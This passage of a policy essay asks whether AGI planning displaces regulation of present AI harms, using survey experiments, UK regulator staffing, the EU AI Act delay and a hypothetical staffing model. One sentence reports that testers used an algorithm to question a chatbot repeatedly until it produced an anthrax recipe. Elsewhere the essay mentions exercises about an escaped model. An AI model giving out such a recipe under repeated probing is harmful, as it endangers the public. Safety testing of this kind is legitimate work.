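Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about attention in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

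The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value corrects for testing many hypotheses, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
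| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Most ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or barely moved, whereas they should have fallen if frightening headlines distracted people from those harms. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

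The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which just missed the conventional cut-off for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, and its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which makes a fall that large unlikely. However, all the participants in Study 3 were American, while half of those in Study 2 were British, so a small distraction effect in Britain remains possible.

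The experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that people can't worry about both kinds of harm. But a survey participant can worry about both without giving anything up, whereas a regulator that assigns an investigator to one case has to take that person off another. Participants also saw the headlines only once, while a minister may hear about superintelligence every week for years.

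Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with officials, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could have one of two groups of regulators take part in an AGI exercise, then ask both groups to divide the same budget between current cases and future risks.

### Staff and money

Britain has the most useful figures because it has both a well-funded testing institute and many regulators that complain of shortages. According to DSIT (2025), then the science ministry, the AI Security Institute had a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and was to receive £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. It has roughly 100 employees, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

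The Lords committee asked ten regulators about their specialist staff. The answers are almost three years old, and some of the regulators have probably hired since.

| Regulator | A harm it deals with | Specialist staff, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination | No AI governance specialists and no data scientists |
| Ofcom | Online dangers to children | 60 data scientists and machine learning experts, but no dedicated AI governance staff |
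| Information Commissioner's Office | Misuse of personal data | 9 on AI governance |
| Financial Conduct Authority | Financial fraud | More than 75 data scientists |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Unsafe medical software | 1.5 AI governance specialists and 2 data scientists |

The contrast between the institute and the equality commission is the best argument for the objection. The commission wanted data scientists but couldn't afford them. It has since warned that without strong regulation, AI could cause another scandal like the one over Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. Splitting £60 million a year equally among the 13 or more British regulators with some responsibility for AI would give each at most about £4.6 million.

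But AGI planning did not cause the commission's shortage. The EHRC's *Strategic Plan 2025–28* says the commission's budget has fallen since 2010 while its duties have grown. The institute opened only in 2023. Its money also comes from the science ministry's research budget, and makes up about 0.4 per cent of that budget over the four years from 2026/27. If ministers closed the institute, the commission would not automatically get any of the money.

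There is better evidence of competition inside the ministry. In March 2023, the government promised central teams to help regulators deal with AI. That November, as the government launched the institute, officials from Ofcom and the ICO told the Lords committee that they still didn't know what form these teams would take. The ministry later said the teams had 23 staff in total. The committee plausibly blamed "prioritisation choices" for the delay, but it did not show that anyone had moved from the central teams to the institute.

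The institute's remit has also narrowed. Officials had told the Lords committee that it would examine harms to society and work with professional ethicists. In February 2025, the UK government renamed it and announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

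Here one kind of work did displace another, but the priority went to security in general rather than to AGI. The same announcement created a team to study criminal uses of AI, including the production of child sexual abuse images, which is a present harm. A critic could fairly say that the change displaced work on discrimination, but not that it displaced all work on present harms.

Regulators still say they are short of resources. The equality commission, the ICO and Ofcom raised the problem with Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, according to Computer Weekly. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that peers have since asked whether regulators will get the skills and staff for the extra work the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will give them. Displacement seems most likely in a case like this, where legislators add a duty concerning AI agents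 and the same employees have to carry it out.

No public body appears to have published figures on staff or money moved from work on present harms to AGI planning. Most regulators may have moved little of either. The ICO's scenarios, for example, exclude AGI.

### Why did governments delay ordinary AI rules?

The European Union has postponed its rules on high-risk AI, such as recruitment software, which is the largest recent setback for regulation of present harms. If AGI planning were displacing ordinary regulation, this postponement would be an obvious place to find evidence of it.

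The official reasons for the delay are more mundane. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes it to late technical standards and late national supervisory arrangements, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge, also said that standards and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

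Critics of the delay point to the influence of business. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites an analysis by two campaign groups, which found that 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 per cent with non-governmental organisations. These figures do not prove that lobbying caused the delay, but they are consistent with how politicians spoke about the changes at the time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that politicians presented them as simplification and protection for Europe's competitiveness. She thinks the original rules demanded too much, and that the EU only postponed them without fixing them.

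Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models in place. This fits the displacement theory, but the more likely reason is that the general-purpose duties already applied and had a finished code of practice. Perhaps the Commission's staff would have produced guidance on recruitment software sooner if they had not been working on that code. Nobody seems to have shown this, and it would not explain why member states were late to set up their own authorities.

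The EU also strengthened some protections against present harms. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The same law lets more companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The objection applies more closely to Britain, where the government promised a law on the most powerful AI models in 2024. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness complained that ministers had described the law's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected it to do little about systems such as ChatGPT. A promised bill can displace other legislation even if it never passes, because ministers can answer complaints by pointing to it.

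The King's Speech of 2026, which set out the British government's legislative programme, contained no AI bill for current or future models and instead announced a Regulating for Growth Bill, according to the charity Glitch's *AI*. In the same evidence, Glitch called the government's public position on AI "uncritical and deregulatory". In both Britain and the EU, economic growth seems to compete for legislative time much more strongly than AGI does.

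### What both kinds of work need

Supporters of AGI planning often reply that it needs the same basic capabilities as ordinary regulation. This is partly true. The Lords committee found that regulators generally lacked both staff who could carry out technical audits and powers to get information from developers. An engineer with those powers could find out why a recruitment tool rejected older applicants or, in an emergency, which model was attacking a bank.

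Testing skills also transfer to some extent. When The New York Times visited the AI Security Institute, four specialists were using an algorithm to ask a chatbot thousands of questions until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. A similar method could show whether an image generator would undress a photograph of a real person, but somebody has to decide to run that test. In a debate recorded by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's pre-release analysis of models had not prevented Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images.

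Incident reporting for present harms can also be only partly reused for AGI. Gomez and colleagues divide reporting into three layers, which are the available data, the definitions of harm, and the triggers that use both. A regulator can use the same data for present harms and AGI, but it needs separate definitions for an escaped model and for emotional dependence on a chatbot. The researchers warn that when definitions are missing, triggers tend to cover only the harms already defined. A system meant to cover all harms could therefore record every stolen model but miss the continuing harms that current incident rules already handle badly.

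| Measure | Use against present harms | Use in preparing for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Power to demand information about an AI system | High | High |
| Engineers who can test models | High | High |
| Incident reports | High, if the definitions cover these harms | High |
| Audits of recruitment software for bias | High | Very little |
| Legal help for victims of discrimination | High | None |
| Exercises about an escaped model | Little, apart from practice in coordination | High |
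| Power to disconnect a data centre | Occasional, for example in a cyberattack | High |

These ratings are judgements, but they suggest a sensible order for a regulator with little money. It should start with the first three measures, which are close to no-regret, and acknowledge that an exercise simulating an escaped AI model will not help anyone who has been unfairly refused a job.

### A regulator with 100 staff

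The size of an AGI preparation programme matters more than whether one exists. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator has 100 staff, including 70 caseworkers. Each caseworker closes 40 cases a year, so together they close all 2,800 that arrive. The regulator then moves some of them to AGI preparation.

| Programme | Posts taken from casework | Cases closed a year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
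| None | 0 | 2,800 | 0 |
| Small team that works only on AGI | 4 | 2,640 | 160, or 6% |
| Small team that spends half its time on current cases | 4 | 2,720 | 80, or 3% |
| Large programme that works only on AGI | 20 | 2,000 | 800, or 29% |

The small team of four might have a planner, an analyst who tracks indicators and two engineers. If the team spent half its time on current cases, it would need to make the remaining 66 caseworkers only 3 per cent faster to eliminate the backlog. Two engineers who could read an AI system's records might manage that, but they could not make up for the loss of 20 caseworkers.

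Counting posts understates the cost, because engineers are expensive. Staff below senior level at the AI Security Institute can earn up to £145,000 a year. If a caseworker earned £40,000, two engineers on £145,000 would cost as much as about seven caseworkers, who would close 280 cases a year between them. A regulator with a fixed budget should probably borrow engineers from the institute or share them with other regulators before hiring its own.

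Who bears the shortfall also matters. If the regulator took all four posts from the team that handles discrimination complaints, an average loss of 6 per cent could leave victims of discrimination waiting a year longer. Managers should therefore state where each post comes from and publish the effect on waiting times, which would also begin to supply the missing evidence.

### When urgent cases crowd out planning

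Inside regulators, handling complaints may displace AGI planning more often than the reverse. Someone is waiting for a response to each complaint, often by a deadline, but nobody chases a late scenario review.

Rules for setting priorities can make this worse, even when they are reasonable for a body with little money. The equality commission's strategic plan favours action where there is clear evidence of need, where the commission can make a unique contribution, and where it has a good prospect of bringing about change. AGI planning would fail the first test every year until AGI was close, when it would be too late for some preparations.

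There is also little direct evidence here, since public bodies rarely disclose a failure to plan. Political upheaval can interrupt the work. When Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science ministry in July 2026, Lord Tarassenko warned that its replacement would take 12 months to settle, about as long as three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly. He asked for assurances that the AI Security Institute would not lose momentum.

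A regulator can guard against both kinds of displacement by setting a minimum and a maximum for AGI work. The regulator in the example might reserve one post that managers could not reassign to casework, and cap the programme at four posts unless an agreed trigger was met. The reserved post would keep the contact list and the indicators up to date in a busy year. The cap would protect complainants if a chief executive wanted to move too many staff to AGI work, and anyone proposing a fifth post would have to identify which cases could be delayed.
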